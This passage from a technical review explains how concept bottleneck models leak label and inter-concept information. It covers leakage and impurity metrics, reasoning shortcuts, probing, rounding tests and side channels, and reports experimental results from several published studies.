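$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

This keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $\hat c$ for a learned score and $c$ for a true value, the interconcept leakage score for concepts $i$ and $j$ is the amount by which the learned scores exceed the true values, or zero if they do not:

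$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\}$$

The model's overall score is the average over all pairs. For example, suppose half of all birds have a blue forehead, half have a blue crown, and the two agree for 90 percent of birds. $N$ is 0.53 for the true values. If the model's hard scores also agree for 90 percent of birds, the leakage is zero even though the scores are strongly correlated. If they agree for 99 percent, $N$ for the learned scores is 0.92 and the leakage is 0.39.

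The oracle impurity score, from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, makes a similar comparison using small neural networks. For every pair of concepts, one network learns to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the learned score of concept $i$, and its AUC on test data is $\hat\pi_{ij}$. Another learns to predict the same thing from the true value of concept $i$, which gives $\pi_{ij}$. For $k$ concepts, the score is

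$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat\pi_{ij} - \pi_{ij}\right)^2}$$

It is 0 when the learned scores are exactly as informative as the true values, and it is at most 1. Both missing and extra information raise it. The AUCs from Mahinpei and colleagues' three independent concepts would give about 0.25.

Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores, each of which reveals little by itself. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score for this case. For each concept, one removes every learned score whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold $\beta$, ignoring the sign, and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the remaining scores. With $A_j(\beta)$ as the resulting AUC for concept $j$, the score is

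$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} A_j(\beta)\, d\beta$$

A value near 0.5 means that the remaining scores contain no information about the concept. The formula does not subtract the dependence among the true values, so correlated concepts can raise the value even without leakage.

To test both measures, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generated 3,000 combinations of five correlated concepts and built two sets of soft scores by hand. In the pure set, a present concept got a random score between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one got a random score between 0 and 0.05. The impure set used the same ranges but divided each into 16 narrow bands, and the choice of band encoded the values of the other four concepts. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 makes the two sets identical. The oracle score was 0.05 for the pure set and 0.23 for the impure one, and the niche scores were 0.66 and 0.72,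 respectively. Three of four older disentanglement measures showed no significant difference between the sets, and the fourth changed by less than half a percentage point. Even the oracle score understated the impurity, since it would have been about 0.75 if its small networks had decoded the bands perfectly.

Parisini and colleagues found other weaknesses in the oracle score. It was well above zero for models with hard scores and independent training, which by construction cannot leak, and it varied considerably when they recalculated it for the same model. Their own score stayed close to zero for those models. They also checked how well each measure predicted the label accuracy a model loses to leakage when a person replaces all its concept scores with true values. On CUB, the correlation was 0.67 for interconcept leakage and 0.44 for the oracle score, and on a set of skin lesion images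 it was 0.41 and −0.06. The oracle score did slightly better on three of the eight datasets. Leakage about the label usually predicted the loss better than either measure.

Stronger training on concept labels reduced interconcept leakage in models with one number per concept, but never eliminated it. It increased leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector. As the vectors became more informative about their own concepts, they also became more informative about the others.

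### What an encoder learns from correlated concepts

All of these comparisons depend on the test data. If two concepts always occur together in the test set, their true values are maximally dependent, so the interconcept leakage score is zero even if the encoder has learned only one concept and uses it to predict both.

Heidemann and colleagues showed that encoders learn this way. They generated images containing two to four of six solid shapes and controlled how often a torus appeared together with an icosphere, a ball made of flat triangles. They then tested the encoders on images in which all the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every level of training correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at weaker correlations when there was less training data. With a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5 percent for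 the torus and 43.1 percent for the icosphere. An ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal the problem.

Correlation between two concepts sometimes also reduced accuracy on a third. When cubes and toruses always appeared together, accuracy fell to 44 percent for cubes and 77.2 percent for cylinders. The researchers suspect that the encoder no longer learned visual features that cubes and cylinders share. Training a separate network for each concept restored accuracy to about 98 percent for cylinders but did not improve it for cubes.

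A builder without a test set of uncorrelated concepts can split the ordinary test set to check for the effect of correlation. For each pair of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on images where both are present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one is present. On CUB, strongly correlated concepts had lower accuracy when only one was present. The comparison requires enough such images, and only 18 of 903 pairs among the traffic signs had them.

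Giving those images more weight in training also helps. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 percent. At a correlation of 1 there are no such images to weight, so the builder has to collect or generate some.

Other remedies act on the representation. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise concept scores for keeping information about the input while preserving their information about the label. They report less leakage, and a jointly trained model's label accuracy on CUB rose from 70.8 to 72.7 percent. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from a trained network and looks for directions in its feature space that are at right angles to each other but still match their concepts. These directions can be used to add one concept to an image without adding the concepts that usually accompany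 it.

Low impurity does not show that an encoder relies on the relevant parts of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared models that differed in how much their concept scores depended on irrelevant parts of the input. The oracle and niche impurity scores indicated no impurity in any of them, because both metrics compare concept scores with true values and do not measure which input features produced the concept scores.

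### Right labels from wrong concepts

Concepts can be sufficient and perfectly separate and still mean the wrong thing. Suppose a model classifies photographs of a panel with two lamps by whether exactly one is lit. If $c_1$ means "left lamp lit" and $c_2$ means "right lamp lit", the label is $c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which is 1 when the two values differ. Now suppose the encoder has learned both concepts backwards.

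| Left lamp | Right lamp | True label | "Left lit" score | "Right lit" score | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| off | on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts every label correctly even though every concept score is wrong. The interconcept leakage score is zero because the concept scores determine the label and are as independent as the lamps. The oracle impurity score is also zero because its networks learn the reversed meaning. Concept accuracy would be 0 percent, which would reveal the fault, but measuring it requires concept labels. The risk is therefore greatest for models that learn their concepts from the task labels alone.

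Researchers have studied such faults mainly in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and a human-written logical rule computes the label from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model fits the training labels as well as possible using concepts that differ from the true ones. Better optimisation or more data of the same kind can't remove a shortcut, because the fit can't be improved.

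The consequences appear when someone reuses the concepts. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. An encoder that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision every time. But if an ambulance uses the same encoder with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it will not stop for pedestrians.

### When learned concepts must match the intended ones

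Marconato and colleagues show how to count the encoders that fit the labels. Let $g$ be a combination of true concept values, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the encoder reports for it, and $\beta$ the rule. The count is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\left\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. For the two lamps, there are four combinations, and the encoder can report each of them in two ways that give the right label. That makes $2^4 = 16$ encoders, of which 15 are shortcuts. The table shows how many remain when the builder adds a constraint.

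| Added constraint | Encoders that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| True value of the left lamp for one combination | 8 |
| True value of the left lamp for all four combinations | 1 |
| A second task: are both lamps lit? | 4 |
| Different combinations must get different scores | 4 |
| A separate encoder for each lamp, which sees only that lamp | 2 |
| Separate encoders and the second task | 1 |

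Each concept label on a new combination halves the count. Labelling the left lamp for all four combinations is enough, because the rule then fixes the right lamp. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) found that the number of concept labels needed grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations, which doubles with each added yes-or-no concept.

A second task helps when its rule distinguishes the confused concepts. The rule "both lit" separates two lit lamps from two dark ones, so it rules out an encoder that reverses lit and dark. It does not identify which lamp is lit when only one is, unless each encoder receives only one lamp as input. Finding enough tasks that share concepts can be difficult.

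Requiring the encoder to give different scores to different combinations of concepts prevents it from merging those combinations. Builders can encourage this by training the model to reconstruct its input from the concepts. GlanceNets, an earlier kind of concept-based model, combine reconstruction with concept labels. Reconstruction alone would not fix the lamps, because reversed scores still differ for each combination. Separate encoders leave only the correct solution and the reversed one, and one labelled photograph is then enough to tell which is correct.

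Concept bottleneck models usually learn the label predictor as well as the concept encoder, which allows more shortcuts. For the lamps, 168 pairs of encoder and label predictor give the right labels. Bortolotti and colleagues accept a pair if it matches the true concepts and rule, allowing for reordered concepts or swapped values. Eight pairs qualify, including the reversed encoder with the XOR rule. This test is reasonable when the learned concepts have no names yet, since a person can name the first one "left lamp dark", but it doesn't help when the display already labels that concept "left lamp lit".

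Bortolotti and colleagues call the other 160 pairs joint reasoning shortcuts. They prove that if a task has no such shortcuts, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, apart from reordering and swapping. Researchers who study learned representations call this property identifiability, meaning that only one solution fits the data, apart from harmless relabelling. The proof relies on the two assumptions behind the count, and also assumes that the label predictor never becomes more confident by spreading probability over concept combinations that lead to different labels.

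Their experiments compare a task without shortcuts to one with many. In the first, a model is given images of two handwritten digits and learns to predict their sum. When one encoder processes both digits, two images of a 3 add up to 6 only if the encoder outputs 3 for each. In the second task, the model predicts only whether the sum is odd, so the encoder only needs to tell odd digits from even ones. On the first task, a bottleneck model trained without concept labels had a concept F1 score of 0.99 (1 is perfect) and a label score of 0.98. On the second, its scores were 0.09 and 0.90. A different model that was given the correct rule for the second task scored 0.99 on labels but only 0.43 on concepts.

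Adding reconstruction, or a penalty that spreads predictions evenly over the possible concept values, did not improve the concepts or the rule on the second task. Training the encoder to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image stopped it from merging digits but did not make the concepts more accurate. Concept labels improved every measure.

Even full concept labels may not be enough when concepts are correlated. Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even task but left out of training all pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested models on those pairs. A model can fit the training data by scoring each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtracting the second score from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 for the omitted pairs.

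| Training | Label F1 on familiar pairs | Label F1 on missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With true rule outputs for the label predictor | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With concept labels for the encoder | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| With both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The rule's true outputs pair the true digits with the correct answer, as in independent training. Bortolotti and colleagues explain that concept labels determine what the encoder should output, but the label predictor can still use either of two strongly correlated concepts in place of the other. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule averaged only 0.69 when given the true digits of the missing pairs, and its score varied widely between runs.

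## Testing whether the label comes from the concepts alone

Concept labels mainly determine which side of 0.5 a soft score falls on, so the score's exact value can carry other information. A model can score every concept correctly and still get its label from this extra information. This is called task leakage, and it occurs when a concept's representation has more information about the label than the concept's true value does. Comparing the concepts with the image does not reveal it. A radiologist who reads "bone spurs, 0.83" looks for spurs and finds them, while the label predictor may be using the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 to separate moderate knee cases from severe ones.

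### How label information gets into a concept score

In joint training, the label penalty and the concept penalty both adjust the encoder. Suppose that species C and D both have red wings and that no listed concept separates them. If "red wing" scores 0.91 for both, the label predictor can do no better than give each species a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy penalty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training lowers the score for species D to 0.83, the concept penalty on D's photographs rises from $-\ln 0.91 \approx 0.09$ to $-\ln 0.83 \approx 0.19$. With the weight $\lambda = 0.01$ that Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only about 0.001 to the total. A label predictor that separates 0.91 from 0.83 can then bring the label penalty close to zero. Both scores still round to "present", so concept accuracy stays the same.

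Training the encoder without the label removes this incentive but not the leakage. An encoder learns a boundary between inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, and a soft score depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. For example, a brown wing might score 0.02 for "red wing" and an orange one 0.20, although both are correctly "absent". Mahinpei and colleagues point out that such scores necessarily encode how the data are spread across the boundary. A label predictor can use several scores together, like coordinates, to recover much of the original input.

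They illustrated this with 900 points in a plane, divided into three regions that served as concepts. The line between the two labels cut across the regions, so the true concepts predicted the label with only 74.5 percent accuracy. A label predictor trained on the encoder's soft scores reached 95.9 percent, close to the 99.3 percent of a network that received the points' positions directly. The encoder identified the right region for only 87 percent of points, but its scores preserved most of the geometry. When they passed the scores through a sigmoid function, accuracy fell to 89.5 percent. The amount of leakage therefore depends on technical choices as well as on how the concepts relate to the label.

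### Leakage in three small experiments

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck, once for each of the ten concepts. They compared these models with a concept oracle, a predictor that receives the true concept value instead of a score. One finding in one place is weak evidence of overall severity, so a model that relied only on that finding should have about as much error as the oracle. The table gives the root mean square errors in grade points, averaged over five runs.

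| Model | Concept 7 alone | Range over the ten single concepts | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.76 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.80 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 7 alone, the joint model's error was 0.47 and the oracle's was 0.80. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which has no bottleneck, had an error of 0.44 on the same dataset. The joint model therefore used a single number to pass on nearly everything a network can extract about severity, and it made little difference which concept the number was named after.

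The independent and sequential models came much closer to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method that works as intended. Their figures are also weak evidence of leakage without joint training. The sequential model's error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09 grade points, and equal for the tenth. Part of this advantage could come from the model's scores being less noisy than the radiologists' grades.

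Mahinpei and colleagues tested separate training on a task where the true concept values could not help predict the label. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a model to predict whether a digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so a predictor that receives their true values can only guess, with 50 percent accuracy. The encoder learned the concepts first, and the label predictor then learned from the encoder's soft scores and reached 69 percent accuracy. The two scores correlated with the main direction of variation among the images (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

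In another of their experiments, one can calculate exactly how accurately the concepts alone can predict the label. Three hidden numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each independently positive or negative with equal probability. The label is 1 when at least two are positive. The input consists of seven functions of the three numbers, and the only concepts are the signs of $x$ and $y$.

| Signs of $x$ and $y$ | Share of all cases | Label |
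|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1/4 | Always 1 |
| One positive, one negative | 1/2 | 1 if $z$ is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Both negative | 1/4 | Always 0 |

Half of the cases with label 1 are in the top row and half in the middle row. Half of the cases with label 0 are in the bottom row and half in the middle row. If one draws a random case with each label, both come from the middle row with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. The two known signs cannot rank such a pair, so it counts as half right. In every other pair, the case with label 1 ranks higher. The best possible AUC is therefore

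$$\tfrac34 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.875$$

A network given the two true signs reached exactly this value, while the jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 0.999. The jointly trained model's accuracy was above 90 percent, although the two signs allow at most $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75$ percent. (Mahinpei and colleagues put that maximum at about 83 percent, but their own network with the true signs got 75 percent.) The two named scores also contained information about the missing sign, the sign of $z$. Each score predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

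### Comparing the model with a concept oracle

The simplest test for task leakage is to train a predictor, called an oracle, on the true concept values and compare its accuracy with the full model's. If the full model is more accurate on new inputs, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the true values. The comparison is fair only if the oracle is as accurate as possible, so a builder should try several kinds of classifier. Errors in the concept labels also make an oracle look worse than it should, so the 37 percent for CUB's crowdworker marks is only a rough reference.

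A model that does worse than its oracle may still leak, because errors in detecting concepts can hide the benefit of the leaked information. With all ten X-ray concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42 and the oracle's was 0.16. Margeloiu and colleagues saw the leakage only when they removed concepts. Removing concepts can also reveal leakage in concept embedding models. Parisini and colleagues recount that removing up to 90 percent of the concepts from such a model on CUB left its label accuracy essentially unchanged. If the model's label predictions depended on the named concepts, removing most of them should have lowered its accuracy.

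The comparison can also cover how much each concept matters. Margeloiu and colleagues estimated each CUB concept's importance for the predicted species and compared the estimates for trained models with those for the oracle. The share of variance explained was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. A joint model can therefore be misleading about which concepts matter even when its accuracy looks normal.

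### Rounding the scores

Rounding each score to present or absent removes the decimals. If a label predictor trained on the unrounded (soft) scores is much more accurate than one trained on the rounded (hard) scores, the decimals contain information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with meaningless concepts. They divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with randomly placed planes in pixel space, recorded which side of each plane an image fell on, and then predicted whether the digit was even.

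| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all the pixels was right 99 percent of the time, and the soft scores for 100 meaningless concepts recovered most of that accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend treating a large gap between soft and hard scores as a sign of a problem with the concept list. The concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse. If they are too coarse, an expert could look at what the soft scores separate and define finer concepts.

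A quicker test leaves the label predictor unchanged and replaces the model's concept predictions with rounded versions. Skirzyński and colleagues did this on their cartoon-robot task, using only the robots and concepts that their procedure had selected for correction. Rounding changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, so a model that used only the presence or absence of each concept should have given the same labels. For a label-free model, which takes its concept labels from CLIP, they replaced each selected score with a very low or very high one from its training range. Its accuracy on those robots fell by 11.3 percentage points. Supplying the true concept values instead lowered it by 14.7 points, so most of that loss came from replacing the soft scores, not from the new values. With human-style concept labels, the standard model lost no accuracy, but the concept embedding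 model lost 16 to 18 points.

This quick test can exaggerate leakage. The label predictor was trained on soft scores, so accuracy may fall partly because rounded scores differ from its training data. Training a new label predictor on the rounded scores removes that problem, but both versions of the test still discard legitimate uncertainty. Rounding turns scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both into "present", although a label predictor should give them different weight.

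### Probing the scores and the vectors

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to see what information they hold. Probes are especially useful for concept embedding models, in which people read one thing and the label predictor receives another. For each concept, the encoder of such a model produces a vector $\hat c^{+}$ for "present", a vector $\hat c^{-}$ for "absent", and a soft score $\hat c$. The label predictor receives the mixture

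$$\hat c\,\hat c^{+} + (1 - \hat c)\,\hat c^{-}$$

The concept labels supervise only the score. Parisini and colleagues note that the vectors can therefore pass any amount of information about the input to the label predictor, as long as the right score can still be computed from them.

Saralajew and colleagues measured this on CUB. They froze each trained model and fitted linear probes that predicted the species from its soft scores, from its rounded scores, and from its vectors. The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the soft-score probe's accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy depends on information outside the scores that people see. The table covers jointly trained models that learned either from one list of concept labels per species or from the crowdworkers' original marks for each photograph.

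| Model and concept labels | Own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 |
| Concept embedding, per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 |
| Standard, per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 |
| Concept embedding, per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 |

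A standard model has no path around its scores, so its gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points probably reflect differences between fitting a probe and training the model's own label predictor. The concept embedding model's gap of 7.2 points is not far above that level, but its gap of 15.3 points with per-photograph labels is much stronger evidence that it uses information beyond its scores. The probe on the vectors came within two points of the model's own accuracy in one case and slightly exceeded it in the other. This confirms that the missing information is in the vectors and makes it unlikely that linear probes were too weak.

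A small bypass gap does not show that the scores contain only the concepts. The standard model trained on per-photograph marks has a gap of only one point, so its label does come from the scores. But a probe on its soft scores identified 57.2 percent of birds, compared with 37.5 percent from the true marks, so the scores contain information beyond the concepts.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's vectors, but a builder needs other evidence, such as the bypass gap, to show that the label depends on it. Skirzyński and colleagues asked whether a concept embedding model's vectors could make up for a concept list that described only the robot foot shapes seen in training. A probe trained on robots with new foot shapes could tell from the vectors whether the feet were pointy or flat with at least 99 percent accuracy in each of four runs. But when they trained the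 probe on familiar robots, which the model's label predictor had also been trained on, its accuracy on the new ones ranged from 30 to 90 percent. The model itself made little use of the information.

### Where the extra information on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in a single model to find out how species information enters the scores. They varied how much of the photograph could influence a score. A ResNet50 lets the whole image influence every score, while a BagNet scores small square patches separately and keeps the highest result. Each model in the table learned from per-species concept labels, and a linear probe then predicted the species from its frozen soft scores.

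| What each score can depend on | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |

The model in the top row was trained without species labels, yet a probe could predict the species from its concept scores 72 percent of the time. This is possible because every image of a species has the same concept labels, so a model can predict them by recognising the species. Restricting each score to a patch of the image made this harder and lowered the probe's accuracy to 43 percent. Adding joint training raised it to 55 percent and lowered concept accuracy by almost 20 points. The damage is therefore visible in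 concept accuracy, unlike in models where only the decimals of the scores leak information.

Saralajew and colleagues point out that 43 percent is close to the 37 percent that the crowdworkers' marks support. The match is less exact than it looks, because small patches also remove legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a whole wing, and the patch model that learned from per-photograph marks reached only 25 percent. The researchers also caution that ResNet50 and BagNet differ in more than patch size. Still, the probe's accuracy fell with every reduction in patch size, so the direction of the effect is clear.

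The length of a feature vector is another possible route. In a standard model, the score before the sigmoid function for concept $i$ is

$$w_i^\top g(x) = \|w_i\|\,\|g(x)\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $g(x)$ is here the internal feature vector that all concepts share, $w_i$ is the concept's own vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Only the angle shows how well the image matches the concept, but the two lengths accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, while species accuracy collapsed from 39.8 to 3.4 percent. They conclude that length carries information about the species. Some of the collapse may have another cause, because a single vector of fixed length cannot point towards many different concepts at once.

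### The concepts-task leakage score

Accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on the information available to it. Parisini and colleagues therefore measure task leakage with mutual information. Let $U(a) = I(a; y)/H(y)$ be the share of the uncertainty about the label $y$ that knowing $a$ removes. For the learned score $\hat c_i$ and true value $c_i$ of concept $i$, the concepts-task leakage score is

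$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\{0,\; U(\hat c_i) - U(c_i)\}$$

The model's overall score is the average over all concepts. In the task with three signs, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If $x$ is positive, the label is 1 with probability 3/4, so the sign of $x$ provides $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits about the label. If the learned score for that sign revealed the label completely, it would provide 1 bit, and its leakage would be 0.81.

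The leakage score can distinguish models that perform identically in ordinary tests. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, with concept weights $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 0.01. Both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect label accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model's label accuracy did not change, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model also had the higher leakage score. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this drop in label accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and on CUB it was 0.72.

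A low leakage score is much weaker evidence than a high one. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated leakage scores for four architectures in a single run on the robot task. The standard model scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and a model that represents each concept as a random vector 0.108. An energy-based model, which learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together, scored 0.002 and also had no interconcept leakage. Anyone choosing by leakage alone would have picked it. But until somebody corrects a concept, this model predicts the label from its encoding of the image without using the concept scores, which is why those scores contained no hidden label information. A builder should therefore confirm that the model computes the label from the concept scores before interpreting a leakage score.

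The formula examines one concept at a time, so it can miss leakage that is spread over several. Suppose two scores each encode a hidden random bit, and the label is 1 when the bits differ. Neither score alone provides any information about the label, but together they determine it. A probe that receives all the scores and can combine them would detect this leakage. The formula is also unsuitable for vectors. Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a single true value from the estimate for a vector would give a biased result. For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues therefore report $U(v_i)$ without subtracting anything, where $v_i$ is the mixed vector that the label predictor receives, and compare it across models.

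### Design choices that increase leakage

Using their scores, Parisini and colleagues identified four causes of leakage that a builder can control.

| Cause | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Too little weight on concept labels | Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but only to a minimum above zero |
| A representation richer than the concept | Unbounded logits leaked more than scores between 0 and 1 |
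| An incomplete set of concepts | Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons |
| A label predictor too simple for the true rule | Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons |

The last cause is easy to overlook because builders often choose a linear label predictor for interpretability. If the true rule is not linear, training can compensate by distorting the concept scores until a linear combination works. The weights are then easy to read, but they apply to scores that no longer represent the named concepts. Increasing $\lambda$ was generally not enough to correct this, and a very high $\lambda$ can make training fail. On one synthetic task, only three of five models exceeded 90 percent label accuracy once $\lambda$ reached 10, and on another task, leakage began to rise again.

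Based on these results, Parisini and colleagues recommend first testing completeness on the true concept values, starting with a linear label predictor and then trying more flexible ones. If the set is incomplete, a model with hard scores will lose accuracy, and a model with soft scores will probably leak. If nobody can label more concepts, they advise concluding that the task is unsuited to a concept-based approach with that dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that some leakage can be useful in this situation.

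If a flexible label predictor succeeds where the linear one fails, the builder has to choose between easily read weights and concept scores with little leakage. The builder next picks a representation no richer than the annotations, such as a score between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no concept. For soft scores, the builder then raises $\lambda$ and uses the leakage scores to find the range of $\lambda$ where leakage is lowest.

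Models that take their concepts from CLIP need the same checks. Parisini and colleagues argue that these models behave like sequentially trained ones, whose soft scores are known to leak. They suggest testing such a model on a dataset with human concept labels, because computing the leakage score requires true concept values.

### Hard scores

Passing only hard scores to the label predictor removes all the information in the decimals. Galliamov and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance on CUB and on AwA2, a set of about 37,000 animal photographs labelled with 85 attributes. The columns marked "with penalty" give results for the same models with the researchers' penalty on information about the input.

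| Model | CUB | CUB with penalty | AwA2 | AwA2 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Hard scores, joint | 65.0% | 65.4% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| Soft scores, independent | 63.9% | 64.3% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| Hard scores, independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 83.6% | 82.3% |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% | 77.7% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | – | 89.3% | – |

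Under joint training, hard scores lowered label accuracy by 5.8 points on CUB and 2.3 on AwA2. Under independent training, they lowered it by 1.6 points on AwA2 and raised it slightly on CUB.

Researchers disagree about whether hard scores eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues argue that an independently trained model with hard scores cannot leak, because the label plays no part in training the encoder and rounding removes any excess information. They measured leakage scores close to zero for such models. Mahinpei and colleagues, and Saralajew and colleagues, found that hard scores can still provide more label information than people would expect.

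An invented example shows how a hard score can leak. Suppose the beak is curved in 70 percent of photographs of species A and 30 percent of those of species B, and the two species are equally common. The true concept then identifies the species 70 percent of the time. If beaks are hard to make out in the photographs, the best strategy for an encoder, even one trained without species labels, is to recognise the species from its plumage and output "curved" for A and "not curved" for B. It will be right about the beak 70 percent of the time, but the label predictor can now identify the species of every bird from this one hard score. The score provides 1 bit about the species, compared with 0.12 bits for the true concept, so the leakage is 0.88 bits.

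Saralajew and colleagues' probe results include a real case of this, though the model was trained jointly. For the standard model trained on per-photograph marks, the probes identified 52.1 percent of birds from the rounded scores, compared with 37.5 percent from the marks themselves. Some of this difference could be legitimate if the model detects certain features more reliably than the crowdworkers did.

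With per-species concept labels, neither rounding nor the leakage score is a useful test. A full list of hard scores can then identify the species, so the probes lost less than one point from rounding. The leakage score fails because the species completely determines each true concept value, so $I(c_i; y) = H(c_i)$. A hard score cannot share more information with the label than its own entropy $H(\hat c_i)$, which is close to $H(c_i)$ if the model predicts "present" about as often as it appears in the true labels. The leakage score will then be near zero even for an encoder that recognises the species and looks up its concept labels. This probably explains much of the disagreement about CUB, since Parisini and colleagues used per-species labels there.

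Mahinpei and colleagues used random planes to define one hundred hard, meaningless concepts, which predicted whether a number was odd or even with 78 percent accuracy. This is not leakage in the strict sense, because the concepts' true values were themselves informative. But it shows that good label accuracy from hard scores doesn't prove the concepts are sensible.

### Side channels and autoregressive models

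Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed two other remedies in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). One adds a side channel, a separate path that carries information the concept set may be missing to the label predictor, so the named scores are less likely to encode it. In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison on CUB with 22 concepts, the model with extra unnamed units was over 25 points more accurate, which shows how much such a path can contribute to predicting the label.

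The extra channel leaves part of every prediction without an explanation in terms of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) notes that this part bypasses the bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on the channel so heavily that it is equivalent to an ordinary network. A builder can measure this reliance by disconnecting the channel and recording how far accuracy falls. Moreau and colleagues also describe a text model that removes the channel after training.

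Extra capacity doesn't reliably keep other information out of the named scores either. In the task with three signs, Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit that could have learned the sign of $z$, but it did so inconsistently across runs, with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. The two named scores still predicted the sign of $z$ with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, slightly below the 0.75 they had without the spare unit.

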